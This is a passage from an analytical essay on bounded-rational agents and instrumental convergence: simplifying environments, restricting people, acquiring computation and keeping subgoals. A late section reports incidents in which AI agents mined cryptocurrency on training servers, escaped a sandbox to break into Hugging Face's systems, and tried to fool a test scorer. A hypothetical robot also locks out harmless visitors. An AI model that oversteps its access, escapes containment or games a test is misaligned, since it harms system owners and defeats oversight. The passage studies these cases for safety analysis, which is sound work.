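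An ideal agent would also find some of these moves useful. Turning a shape as it enters the screen reveals its hidden part up to 0.3 seconds early, and no amount of computation could replace that evidence. But an ideal agent would never need to turn a fully visible shape to see whether it fits.

### Keeping a place in order

An arrangement can stay useful for more than a single move. *The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) describes a cook who wanted to spread slices of tomato, mushroom and pepper evenly around an unfamiliar platter. She laid out each vegetable in a row instead of counting the slices or measuring the platter. She could then see how much was left from the length of the row, which people judge more reliably than area or volume.

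Kirsh also describes arranging his own kitchen so that he has fewer actions to consider. He puts unwashed vegetables beside the sink and washed ones beside the chopping board, so he can see from a vegetable's position what to do with it next and hardly needs to remember a plan. He doubts that anyone can meaningfully measure how much computation such arrangements save, because people have their own shortcuts.

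*Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (Hammond and Converse, 1991) points out that an agent that acts in the same world for a long time can create and maintain regularities. Researchers on planning and learning usually assume that an agent finds and exploits regularities that already exist. *The stabilization of environments* (Hammond, Converse and Grass, 1995) develops the idea of creating them. For example, an agent can restock the pantry before anyone needs a particular ingredient, or return a hammer to the same hook.

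*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) gives the example of a driver who always keeps a torch in the car. The driver has to replace the batteries and put the torch back after use, but doesn't have to plan for a breakdown in the dark before every journey. Hospitals do something similar on a larger scale. Staff can't see germs, so they routinely wash their hands and disinfect surfaces, whether or not anything is contaminated, and would do so even if the hospital temporarily had no patients.

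Agre and Horswill also wrote Toast, a program that cooks in a simulated kitchen and shows how little computation an orderly place can require. At each step, it picks an ingredient that it has already started to prepare, looks up the next action in a table, and washes any tool that is too dirty to use. It stores no plan and no model of the kitchen. In one run, it made an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and cleaned up, all in 102 steps. This works because each ingredient has only one possible next stage (an egg goes from unbroken to broken, beaten and cooked) and because washing always makes a tool usable again. Agre and Horswill built these properties into the simulation, but a real cook would have to maintain them.

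Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* shows that a designer can replace a mechanism with a more efficient one that behaves in the same way, provided the environment meets a certain condition. An agent can stabilise its surroundings to make such a condition true, so that it can use the more efficient mechanism. It then has a reason to keep the condition true, because its simple program may fail if someone changes the surroundings, for example by rearranging a kitchen. An agent with unlimited computation would work out a new plan at once, so it would have less reason to object.

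### When fewer options are better

An ideal agent that faces a fixed choice alone can never benefit from losing an option, because its best remaining option is at most as good as the best one it had before. When other agents are involved, losing an option can help by influencing them. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it may persuade the enemy that it won't retreat. Losing an option can also help when the choice isn't fixed. Someone who expects to be tempted later may want to lock the biscuits away now.

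A bounded agent can benefit from simpler surroundings even without these complications. Suppose the agent that loses 0.01 for each evaluation faces many choices, each among 100 new options, and can remove every option worth less than 0.5 before it starts. This helps exactly as much as free marks showing which options are above 0.5, because either way the agent evaluates only the better half. If it fixes the number of evaluations in advance, it should now evaluate six options instead of nine, which raises its net result from 0.81 to 0.869. Removing half the options at random would not give it this benefit.

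| Agent | All 100 options | Options below 0.5 removed | Half removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates a fixed number | 0.810 | 0.869 | 0.810 |
| Stops at the best threshold | 0.859 | 0.900 | 0.859 |
| Ideal agent | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

Removing options at random leaves the ideal agent about 0.01 worse off, because the best option is sometimes among those removed. It neither helps nor harms the agent that evaluates a fixed number of options, since that agent would look at only nine in either case. A shorter list therefore helps the bounded agent only if the remaining options are better on average or easier to think about.

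Suppose an agent could give up 0.5 once to keep options worth less than 0.5 out of all its future choices. The agent that evaluates a fixed number of options would make up the loss after 9 choices. The agent with the best threshold has less to gain and would need 13, and the ideal agent would never make it up. Sunehag emphasises that the value of such an investment to an agent with limited capacity for work depends on the agent's later tasks and on the work needed to maintain the investment. If keeping the bad options out also used up 0.03 per choice, the agent that evaluates a fixed number would need 18 choices to make up the loss. If upkeep used up more than 0.059 per choice, that agent should not remove the options.

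A chess player who is well ahead will often exchange pieces, because a position with fewer pieces has fewer possible continuations. If each side has about 30 legal moves per turn, the next four moves, two by each player, can be played in about 810,000 ways, compared with 10,000 if each side has ten. A perfect player in a winning position would not need to exchange pieces, since any winning move would do, but a player with limited computation may reasonably give up some attacking chances for a position it can understand.

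### What the agent gives up

The incentive to simplify can therefore oppose the incentive to keep options open, which is central to the formal arguments that agents will tend to seek power. Suppose an agent must give up 0.005 to keep a random half of its options available. An ideal agent should do so, because it would otherwise lose about 0.01. The agent that evaluates nine options should let them go, because it has no use for them at its present speed.

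That could change if the agent became faster. If each evaluation subtracted 0.0001 from the agent's result instead of 0.01, the agent would do best to evaluate 99 options, and having only 50 would lower its net result by about 0.005. An agent that expects faster hardware soon therefore has more reason to keep options it can't yet examine.

A change in what the agent needs can do much more damage. Suppose it has cleared away every option worth less than 0.5 when a new task reverses all the values, so that an option formerly worth 0.1 would now be worth 0.9. Everything it kept is now worth less than 0.5, and its net result is 0.37 instead of the 0.81 it would have got without clearing. Even if clearing took no effort, a chance of such a reversal above about 12 per cent would make it a bad idea. If the new values were unrelated to the old ones, the agent would lose nothing, since it could still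 evaluate nine options from an ordinary range. The main risk is in clearing thoroughly for a purpose that might later be reversed. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, likewise treats stability as something an agent must trade off against other aspects of learning and planning.

Labelling the bad options is often a good compromise. If reading a label lowers the agent's result by 0.0005, its net result will be only 0.006 lower than if it had removed the bad options, and it still has all 100 options in case its task changes. Removing options is more attractive when the agent can't trust itself to read the labels, or when storing the options uses resources.

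Kirsh illustrates this conflict with someone repairing an old car in a workshop, who keeps the nuts and bolts because they might be useful. Kirsh calls this policy "conservative but rational". But the more parts they keep, the harder it becomes to notice the useful ones. Keeping the bolts in a labelled drawer partly solves the problem, but sorting them takes work.

### When other people are the complexity

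Tidying is usually harmless if the agent tidies only its own things and can undo the changes. The same is true of routines, unless other people have to adapt to them. Shared standards limit more people but can benefit all of them. Agre and Horswill note that shoppers can find the butter in an unfamiliar supermarket because shops usually keep it in an easily recognised dairy section. Even ideal agents can gain from some standards. Two ideal drivers approaching each other on a narrow road would both like a rule about which side to use, because neither can be sure what the other will do.

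Organisations simplify their members' choices too. Agre and Horswill summarise Herbert Simon's 1947 argument that the division of labour, fixed procedures and hierarchy compensate for what individuals can't learn, work out or decide for themselves. A new employee can do useful work without understanding the whole company. But a structure that saves the employee from choosing goals also gives someone else the power to choose them.

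For many agents, other people are the hardest part of the surroundings to predict. If ten people can each do any of three things, there are 59,049 possible combinations of actions. If a rule fixes what eight of them do, nine combinations remain. An ideal agent may also want to restrict people, either because they might interfere with its goal or because it lacks evidence about what they will do. A bounded agent has a further reason, which is that restricting people leaves it fewer combinations to consider, and this applies even to people whose behaviour would do it no harm.

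The chess robot might have video from which an ideal agent could tell that none of the next 200 visitors to its room will touch the plug. The real robot has to analyse the video before each visit to tell this, and it thinks skipping the analysis would be too risky. Each analysis takes 2% of the computing time of a game, so 200 of them will take as much as four games. The robot's goal gives no weight to inconveniencing the visitors, so if it could lock the door in the time it takes to play three games, it should do so, even though none of them is a threat.

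The robot wouldn't lock the door if it could tell who was harmless with less computation, for example by checking a visitors' list it could trust. It also wouldn't lock the door if it cared enough about the visitors, or if it had no control over the lock. So the example shows that a bounded agent may have a reason to restrict people even when an ideal agent with the same goal and evidence would leave them alone, but it doesn't show that bounded agents will generally try to control people.

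An agent can also influence people without restricting what they can physically do. Kirsh notes that supermarket managers put special offers at the ends of aisles and give some brands more shelf space, which changes the choices customers notice. This may make their purchases easier for the shop to predict, but the shop's interests can differ from the customers'.

Sunehag raises a related concern about groups of AI agents, which have to do work to organise themselves. This work can generate shared goals that no user assigned, including keeping the group going. Sunehag argues that developers should train agents to leave authority over social arrangements with their users. This seems a sensible precaution, since an arrangement that helps agents coordinate could also make their coordination harder for people to change. It is much less clear how often the problem will arise in practice.

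### Forests, surnames and planned villages

The best-known account of rulers who simplify the societies they rule is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott. He argues that early modern states knew very little about their subjects' identities, land and harvests. Local people could understand their own naming customs, units of measurement and rights to use land, but officials from the capital often couldn't. States therefore tried to make society "legible", Scott's term for what an outsider can read and administer. They promoted permanent surnames, standard measures and maps that recorded who owned each plot.

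One of his main examples is German forestry from the late eighteenth century onwards. Foresters cared mainly about how much timber a forest would yield, so their calculations left out most of its other plants and animals and most of what villagers used it for. They then replaced mixed forests with rows of trees of the same species and age, which were much easier to count and manage. The first crop grew well, but later ones did worse, partly because the new forest didn't sustain the soil as the old one had.

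The foresters first simplified their model, then simplified the forest to match it. Doing both is more dangerous than doing either alone. If a model leaves out something important, a forester may still find it in the real forest and correct the model. Once the forest resembles the model, the missing thing may be gone. A bounded agent runs the same risk when it uses a simple model to decide what to clear away, because it also uses that model to estimate what it will lose.

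Scott accepts that legibility can do good. The records that help a government tax or conscript people can also help it vaccinate them and pay them pensions. He attributes the worst disasters to a combination of administrative simplification, excessive confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. In the 1970s, for example, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often by force and with little regard for what local farmers knew about their land.

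The comparison with a bounded agent fails in three ways. First, much of what these states lacked was evidence. A tax collector in the capital could not have worked out a distant village's grain harvest even with unlimited computation, so a ruler with unlimited computation would also have wanted a survey. Second, states wanted taxes and soldiers from people who often had good reason to hide, and a ruler with the same aims and unlimited computation would still have tried to stop them hiding. Third, a state is not a single agent with one goal, since an official may support a tidy plan because it helps his career. Scott's cases therefore show how much harm simplification can do when the simplifier has power over others, but they don't show how much of the simplification came from limited computation.

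A modern machine may also have less need to make people legible, because it can process disorder that an eighteenth-century clerk couldn't. If evaluating an option subtracts 0.001 from the agent's payoff instead of 0.01, removing the bad half of the options gains the agent that evaluates a fixed number only 0.019 per choice instead of 0.059. It then takes 27 choices instead of nine to recover a one-off loss of 0.5. A tax office with software that can read old ledgers and convert local units has less reason to make everyone keep accounts in the same way. However, faster software doesn't provide missing evidence or make people willing to pay, so the office still has other reasons to control them.

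## When does it pay to acquire computation and other resources?

An agent with too little computation can simplify its problem, ask for advice, or get more computation. The usual lists of instrumental goals include computing power as a resource, alongside money, energy and materials. An ideal agent may want energy and materials to act with, but it can already compute everything without using time or resources, so it would want a faster computer only to sell it or to keep it from someone else. A bounded agent can use a faster computer for its own thinking, and how much it should give up to get one depends on how much its decisions would improve.

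### The best design for each size of machine

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, describes how an agent's best design changes as its computing power grows. He imagines a designer who can compute anything but has to build a machine that can't. The machine has a memory, a rule *g* for updating the memory after each sensation, and a rule *f* for choosing an action from what the memory contains. Out of the class *C* of machines that fit within the limit, the designer picks

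$$(f,g)^*=\arg\max_{(f,g)\in C}\sum_{\sigma}U(\sigma)\,P\big(\sigma\mid f(x_1),\ldots,f(x_N)\big)$$

Here *x_t* is the state of the memory at time *t*, *σ* is again a complete sequence of sensations, and *U* and *P* are the designer's utility and probabilities. Omohundro calls the result a rationally shaped system. It is much like Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program, but he is mainly interested in what happens as *C* gets larger.

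With almost no computation, the best machine takes the same action whatever it senses. This is enough when the reward is always at the left end of a line, since an ideal agent would also just keep moving left. With a little more computation, the machine can look up a response to what it senses, which lets it reach the centre of a grid if it can sense which side of the centre it is on. With more still, simple learning becomes worthwhile. In Omohundro's example, a gambler who doesn't know what two levers pay tries both for a while and then sticks with the better one.

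Machines that build models of their surroundings and reason about them come next. This design does well when a machine could be in any of several complicated environments and doesn't have enough memory to store a full set of responses for each. The machine can find out which environment it is in, delete the code for the others, and use the space to work out what to do. With still more computation and a long enough life, a machine benefits from metareasoning, then from redesigning the whole system, and finally it can follow the ideal agent's rule.

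Each of these designs is fully rational in some environment, so the value of computation depends on the problem as well as the machine. The machine that only has to move left would gain nothing from a second processor, however slow its first one is.

### Diminishing returns

Omohundro then considers how the expected utility of the best design depends on the computation available. Expected utility rises at first and levels off once the machine can do everything an ideal agent would. He expects the curve to be concave in most cases, meaning that each extra unit of computation adds less than the one before, because the first units capture the broad structure of the environment and later ones only add subtleties. The designer should therefore keep adding computation until the utility gained from one more unit only equals the utility given up to obtain it. He uses this rule to explain why small-brained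 insects persist alongside mammals, since in a simple niche a bigger brain isn't worth the resources it uses.

The agent that evaluates nine of the 100 options follows this rule. Its curve, *k*/(*k*+1), has a slope of 1/(*k*+1)², which falls to 0.01, the amount deducted for each evaluation, at *k* = 9.

Now suppose the agent can get a machine that halves the utility it loses per evaluation, and then another that halves it again.

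| Utility lost per evaluation | Agent that fixes the number in advance | Gain from the latest halving | Agent with the best threshold | Gain from the latest halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.810 | – | 0.859 | – |
| 0.005 | 0.864 | 0.054 | 0.900 | 0.041 |
| 0.0025 | 0.903 | 0.039 | 0.929 | 0.029 |
| 0.00125 | 0.931 | 0.028 | 0.950 | 0.021 |

Each halving is worth roughly 70 per cent as much as the one before. An ideal agent gets 0.990 in every row and gains nothing from any of these machines. Since the other agents can't do better than that, even the fastest possible machine could improve the result by at most 0.18 per choice for the agent that fixes the number in advance, and by at most 0.13 for the agent with the best threshold.

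The agent should also evaluate more options on a faster machine, 13 instead of nine after the first halving and 19 after the second. The total utility it gives up to evaluate them still falls, from 0.09 to 0.065 and then to about 0.048. So an agent's growing use of computation is poor evidence that it has a growing reason to acquire more.

### The resource balance principle

An agent may also do better by reallocating its resources than by acquiring more. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, every subsystem should make the same marginal contribution to expected utility. If extra resources would raise expected utility more in one subsystem than in the others, the agent should shift resources to it until the difference disappears.

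For example, an agent might be able to evaluate 28 options across two sets of 100, one with values up to 1 and the other with values up to 4. It does best to evaluate nine options in the first set and 19 in the second, which yields 4.70 on average. At that point, one more evaluation would add just over 0.009 in either set. The second set has four times the stakes but gets only about twice as many evaluations, because returns diminish there too. An agent that always divided its evaluations evenly would need 32 to do as well.

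Omohundro applies the principle to the storage an agent gives each memory, the hardware it gives each sense organ, and the effort it puts into different mathematical theorems. The principle also applies to the choice between computation and other resources. The chess robot should spend its next pound on processors only if they would win it more games than another chess book or an hour with a tutor. Processors are probably the better purchase if the robot is very slow and has a full library, but not if it is fast and has never seen an opening book.

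### Can spare resources be left unused?

Omohundro thinks the drives apply to bounded systems almost as strongly as to ideal ones. He reasons that almost any goal needs computation or physical action, that both need resources, and that more resources can't make an agent worse off because it can leave the surplus unused. His example of a bounded system is insects, which are very good at avoiding predators although their responses are entirely preprogrammed.

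The premise about surplus resources is correct for the best possible design. A larger machine can run every program a smaller one can, so its best program is at least as good. But in Omohundro's model, an unlimited designer chooses the best program for each size of machine. A larger machine can leave an agent that is already running a program worse off, unless the agent knows when to stop evaluating options. For example, if its program evaluates options until it reaches a limit, raising the limit from nine to 50 reduces its net result from 0.81 to 0.48.

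Keeping resources also uses up resources. Servers need power and storage even when idle. Omohundro acknowledges that other agents may try to steal an agent's resources or trick it into giving them up, so a large stock has to be defended. A bounded agent also has to spend thought on what to do with each new resource, or at least on deciding not to think about it. These burdens don't refute the premise for an agent that can easily discard resources, but they matter for one that can't.

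The insects are weaker evidence than they seem, because natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces. It would produce animals that protect themselves even if self-protection were useless for every other goal. To support the general claim, we would need examples of simple systems that were built for some unrelated purpose but still protect themselves or gather resources.

Omohundro also claims that weaker systems will be driven to increase their resources until they can act on motives they can't yet act on. The concave curve gives this some support, since the weakest systems have the most to gain from a little more computation. But a machine that always takes the same action can't be driven to acquire resources unless that action happens to be acquiring them. Omohundro's argument comes closer to showing that a good designer whose machine would benefit from gathering resources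 has a reason to make it gather them, whether or not the machine could work out why.

### When an acquisition pays for itself

So far we have assumed that getting a faster machine takes no work. Sunehag treats getting a resource and using it as separate tasks, each requiring its own work. For example, a chess endgame table lists the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Consulting the table takes very little work, but building it takes a great deal. To measure what the table saves, Sunehag compares the same player with and without it, in the same position and with the same hints, and counts the work of building it separately.

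If a resource saves *Δ* per task, uses up *κ* per task in upkeep, and takes *C* to acquire, then over *H* tasks it pays for itself when

$$H(\Delta-\kappa)>C$$

with everything in the same units. Suppose the chess robot could build an endgame table in the computing time of 50 games. The table would save it the time of 0.3 games in every game it plays, and maintaining the table would use up 0.05. The net saving is 0.25 per game, so the robot recovers its investment after 200 games. If it expects to play only 150, it should do without the table. If maintenance used up more than 0.3, no number of games would be enough.

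The same analysis applies to the faster machines. Suppose each halving costs 1 to acquire and 0.01 per choice to run. The agent that fixes its number of evaluations recovers the cost of the first halving after 23 choices and the second after 35. The agent with the best threshold uses computation better, so it has less reason to acquire more. It needs 32 and 52 choices to recover the same costs, and it should never buy a fifth halving, because the gain would be slightly less than the running cost.

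How much an agent has to gain from acquiring resources therefore depends on how much of its work still lies ahead. Gallow's agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk has one short task left, so almost nothing that takes time to acquire will pay for itself. An agent that wants to win as many chess games as possible has an open-ended series of them. The same condition accounts for the haste that Omohundro expects of agents acquiring resources, since whatever an agent gets early will serve it in more tasks. (He adds that being first also stops others from getting there.)

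A resource can also stop being worth keeping. Sunehag gives the case of a stored component that saves one unit of work at tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent has used it 10 times after 1,000 tasks and 20 times after a million, so any fixed upkeep per task must eventually exceed the savings. If upkeep is 0.01 units per task, the agent should keep the component up to the 128th task, by which time it has saved 8 units and used up 1.28. Keeping it for another 128 tasks, until its next use, would take 1.28 units to save one. An agent that knew this pattern would therefore throw the component away, even though it would still be useful occasionally. This is an exception to the idea that agents hold on to resources, and it applies to any agent, bounded or unbounded, for which storage uses up something it values.

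Protecting a resource isn't always better than replacing it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance per game that the robot loses its table, and that the upkeep of 0.05 prevents this. If rebuilding the table would take as long as 50 games, the expected loss is 0.5 per game and protection is well worth the upkeep. If a backup would let the robot restore the table in the time of two games, the expected loss is only 0.02 and the robot should leave the table unprotected. Self-protection and resource protection usually appear together on lists of drives, but an agent has less reason to protect any particular thing if it can recover it easily.

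### Alternatives to more hardware

Sunehag gives an example of a shortcut that replaces a great deal of computation. Take a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if it doesn't. Simulating the steps directly to find one cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates. But because 1,024 is a power of two, the contributions of the cells in between cancel in pairs, and the answer depends only on the cell's own starting value and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A machine that reads along the row from one to the other has to pass about a thousand cells. To match this shortcut by buying hardware, an agent would need a machine about 500 times faster, or about 1,000 times faster if the number of steps doubled.

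Some problems have no such shortcut, and finding one can take more work than it saves. Sunehag also warns that a routine chosen because it saves work on training tasks may not save any on later tasks.

Stopping well helps less but is more widely available. When each evaluation subtracts 0.01, an agent that switches from a fixed number of evaluations to the best stopping threshold gains 0.049 per choice, nearly as much as the 0.054 it would gain from a machine twice as fast. Caching, in which an agent saves results it expects to need again, is another substitute. It uses storage to save computing time, so an agent with a large disk and a slow processor should do more of it.

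But a better method does not always reduce the demand for hardware. Suppose success at some task is worth 1, the agent can tell when it has succeeded, and it can keep trying. Sunehag compares two versions of a model, one that succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts and one that succeeds on 40 per cent.

| Price of an attempt | Average number of attempts at 10% success | Average number of attempts at 40% success |
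|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2.5 |

When an attempt costs little, the better model uses a quarter as much computation. When an attempt costs 0.12, the worse model should not try, since a 10 per cent chance of success isn't worth that much. The better model should try, so the improvement creates demand for computation where there was none. We therefore can't assume that agents will lose interest in acquiring hardware as their algorithms improve.

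Adding machines also helps less than one might expect, because somebody has to coordinate them. Sunehag cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on benchmark curves published by OpenAI, that four agents together needed about twice as many tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models produce) as one agent to reach the same score on a set of security tasks. Sixteen agents needed about four times as many as one. If the agents worked at the same speed and divided the work evenly, sixteen would finish in about a quarter of the time one agent would take, rather than a sixteenth. That may still be worthwhile for an agent with a deadline, but not for one that pays by the token.

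### When returns jump

The rule of buying until the slope falls to the price works only if the curve is concave. The chess robot's possible sacrifice is an exception, because enough computation to analyse one defence gains the robot nothing, while enough to analyse both gains it 0.10 of a win. A robot that looked only at the slope would therefore buy neither analysis.

Deadlines can also make the value of extra speed jump. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter has six seconds per letter, so it can't use its best method, which takes seven. A machine 10 per cent faster wouldn't help, because the method would still take about 6.4 seconds. With a 17 per cent increase, the method would finish in time, and more speed would be useless unless the sorter had another method to run.

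In one of Sunehag's examples, a program has to find the single string of *n* zeros and ones that passes a test, and it tries all the candidates in order. If the string has 20 digits and comes last, the search takes 1,048,576 tests, and a program that runs out of computation one test early has not found the string. A hint that gives the first ten digits reduces the search to 1,024 tests. Each correct digit helps as much as doubling the machine's speed, so a short hint can replace a large amount of hardware.

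An agent that doesn't know where in the order the string is can't predict when this jump will come. Every candidate is equally likely to be the right one, so half the tests give the agent half a chance of success, and its expected returns grow in proportion to the number of tests it plans to run. Each failure makes the remaining candidates more likely, so a search that is worth starting is worth continuing until the string is found. Such an agent should therefore be willing to acquire all the computation the search might need, or none.

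The shape of the returns curve matters for instrumental convergence because it affects how much computation agents would acquire. Most of the theory assumes diminishing returns, under which agents with many different goals may all want more computation but be satisfied with a moderate amount. Mathematical search, code-breaking and winning a race against a competitor can be closer to a case where returns jump at a threshold. An agent just short of the threshold could then have a strong reason to get a little more, while an agent far below it would have no reason to.

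### AI agents that used computation nobody had given them

In a few documented cases, AI agents have used computers in ways their developers had not authorised. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes one such case first-hand. An Alibaba-backed team was training ROME, a language model for programming tasks, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. One morning the cloud provider's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining.

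The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred across different training runs, at times when the model was running code. The logs showed that the model itself had opened a remote connection to an outside address and diverted some of the training processors to cryptocurrency mining. Its tasks neither included nor required any of this. *Let It Flow* describes these behaviours as "instrumental side effects" of training a model to use tools.

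ROME's unauthorized cryptocurrency mining does not fit very well with the long-standing warning that powerful AI systems will share instrumental goals whatever their mission, though Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the two. Money is useful for many purposes, and mining turns computation into money. But the processors already belonged to the project, so ROME diverted computation from its tasks instead of gaining any. *Let It Flow* does not describe ROME spending any proceeds or reasoning that money would help. A training episode is also short, which leaves little time for the proceeds of mining to make up for the diverted computation.

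Other explanations seem at least as likely. Training that scores only the final result doesn't discourage side activities that leave the result unchanged, so a habit could appear by chance and persist. The model may also have reproduced a pattern from its training text, since people who break into servers often use them for mining. A hidden instruction in something the model read is harder to rule out than an ordinary intrusion, because it would have led the model to start the actions itself, as the logs showed. The behaviour would be dangerous under any of these explanations, but only some involve the model pursuing resources as a means to an end.

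The other case is larger and better investigated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran programs on its servers and also used a third party's computing environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part, and that their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An OpenAI technical report likewise describes the actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the test.

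This is clearer evidence of instrumental behaviour than the ROME case, because the agents discussed what they were doing and why. But they were after information and access, and computation was at most a tool for getting them. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The curve of utility against computation is flat for such a task, because no amount of honest work would raise the score, so more processors would have been useful only for cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident partly to reward hacking, meaning getting a high score without doing the intended task, and to hard tasks "without a safe exit". Both explanations concern how developers trained and tested the agents, and neither requires a general tendency to gather resources.

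It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for overreach and deception, but these scores don't show whether the agent wanted computation. A list of known incidents also can't provide a rate without a count of the times when no incident occurred.

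An experiment could distinguish between the explanations better than an incident can. Researchers could let agents take extra processors in two sets of tasks, where more computation would raise their scores only in the first. Agents that acquire computation as a means to higher scores should take it mainly in the first set, and should take less when they have a good shortcut or only one task left. Agents that are repeating a habit or copying a pattern should take it about equally often in both sets.

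## Why adopt standing subgoals and plans, and why protect them?

An agent can store its decisions as well as its results. This saves a bounded agent the work of deciding again, so it has a reason to set subgoals, which are goals it pursues in order to achieve something else, and to stick to them. An ideal agent acting alone would gain nothing from storing decisions, because it can work out its best action afresh at every moment.

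Suppose an agent must choose ten times from the same 100 options, and each evaluation still subtracts 0.01. It nets 8.59 in total if it starts a new search every time, and 9.22 if it searches once, notes its choice and repeats it. It does better still by searching longer at the start, because it will use the result ten times. The best threshold rises from 0.859 to 0.955, the search takes about 22 evaluations instead of seven, and the total rises to 9.55. An ideal agent gets 9.90 and doesn't need the note. An agent using the 0.859 threshold would lose about 0.07 if it had to search again, so protecting its note is worth up to that much.

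### Intentions as a limit on deliberation

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman asks why anyone forms intentions about the future instead of deciding when the time comes. One reason is that deliberation takes time and other resources, so it helps to settle some questions before the moment of action. The other is that people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later activities. The second reason could apply even to an ideal agent, because its partners may need to know what it will do.

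Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for a machine whose plans narrow deliberation in two ways. First, an agent that has decided to read a certain book today only has to work out how to get it, from the library or the bookshop, and need not compare everything it could do with the day. Its plans also filter out incompatible options before it weighs them. The filter has to be much quicker than deliberation, so it might check only whether two activities overlap in time, and it may sometimes make mistakes. Plans are partial, so the agent can settle on the bookshop and leave open how to pay. Planning the distant future in detail would probably waste effort.

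An agent that could never reconsider its plans would be dangerous, so the design includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent reconsiders. Bratman and his co-authors imagine a robot called Rosie that sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer display. If Rosie finds that somebody has turned the contrast down, reconsidering is clearly worthwhile, because turning it up is much cheaper than fitting a new tube. If Rosie finds instead that the old tube can be repaired, comparing repair with replacement is complicated. When repair is only slightly better, Rosie would do better to skip the comparison, fit the new tube and go on to the next job.

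No designer can build an override that reopens a plan exactly when this is worthwhile. As Bratman and colleagues remark, an agent with a perfect override would hardly need to deliberate, because it could infer from being about to reconsider that it should switch. Real agents have to rely on habits that are right often enough. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention even if you would reasonably have dropped it had you stopped to think about it.

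### How often to reconsider

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated grid for testing designs of this kind. An agent scores by pushing tiles around obstacles and into holes that appear and disappear. Experimenters can vary how fast the world changes compared with how fast the agent thinks.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version the following year to compare bold agents, which finished a whole plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent their time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents could do better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed when their target had gone or a better one had appeared. The results also depended on how much information the agent had and how reliably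 its actions worked.

The same reversal occurs with the 100 options. Suppose that before each choice there is some chance that all the options take new random values, and that the agent can detect this only by re-evaluating its stored option. A cautious agent re-evaluates it before every choice, and a bold one before every tenth. Either agent starts a new search if it finds that the option's value has fallen below 0.859.

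| Chance of change before each choice | Cautious agent's average net result | Bold agent's average net result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.919 | 0.926 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 0.909 |
| 10% | 0.913 | 0.775 |

The two agents do equally well when the chance of change is a little under 0.5 per cent. Boldness can gain at most 0.009 per choice here, the amount the agent saves by skipping nine checks in ten. If each check subtracted only 0.001, boldness could gain at most 0.0009. An agent should therefore reconsider its plans more often as its thinking gets faster.

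### Which subgoals are worth having?

If you rarely walk from work to the post office, you may find it easier to head for the café you visit every morning and work out the rest from there. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, use this example to introduce a formula for choosing subgoals. The value of planning a route from place *s* to subgoal *z* is

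$$R(s,z)=\mathbb{E}\big[-|\pi|-t\big]$$

where |*π*| is the length of the route and *t* is the time the agent spends finding it. To reach a destination *g*, the agent picks the best sequence from its set of subgoals *Z*, or goes straight to *g*:

$$V_Z^g(s)=\max_{z\in Z\cup\{g\}}\big\{R(s,z)+V_Z^g(z)\big\}$$

The agent has to use the same set of subgoals for every journey it might make, so the value of the set is an average over journeys, weighted by how likely each one is:

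$$V(Z)=\sum_{s,g}p(s,g)\,V_Z^g(s)$$

A subgoal saves planning time because the number of possible routes grows so fast with distance. If an agent can go two ways from every place and its destination is 12 steps away, it has 4,096 routes to search. If it first plans to a halfway point and then plans the rest, it has 64 routes to search each time, or 128 altogether. But the halfway point must be on a good route, or the extra walking will use up the time the agent saved on planning.

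This is why places that many routes pass through make good subgoals. If a single bridge joins two districts of ten places each, 100 of the 190 pairs of places have one place on each side. An agent that uses the bridge as a subgoal can split all 100 journeys between them. A house at the end of a side street would help with almost none of these journeys. The share of shortest routes that pass through a place is called its betweenness centrality.

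Correa and colleagues compared several theories of subgoal choice on all 11,117 connected networks of eight places. The best subgoals depended on how the agent searches. For an agent that looks one step ahead, then two, then three, the best subgoals were much the same as the places with high betweenness, which lie on many of the shortest paths between other places. An agent that wanders at random gains nothing from subgoals, because stopping at one on the way can only lengthen its journey.

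They then tested 806 people on 30 of these networks. Each person made 60 journeys on one network, seeing only the connections from their current place except for an occasional look at the full map. Half the journeys were single steps, which the researchers chose so that the most useful subgoals would not simply be the places people had visited most. Participants then said which places they would use as subgoals. The formula, combined with the step-by-step search method, predicted their answers better than two rival theories in which people divide the network into regions. Betweenness predicted the answers even better. People may use something like betweenness as a shortcut, though probably a rougher version, because calculating it exactly requires finding the shortest routes between every pair of places.

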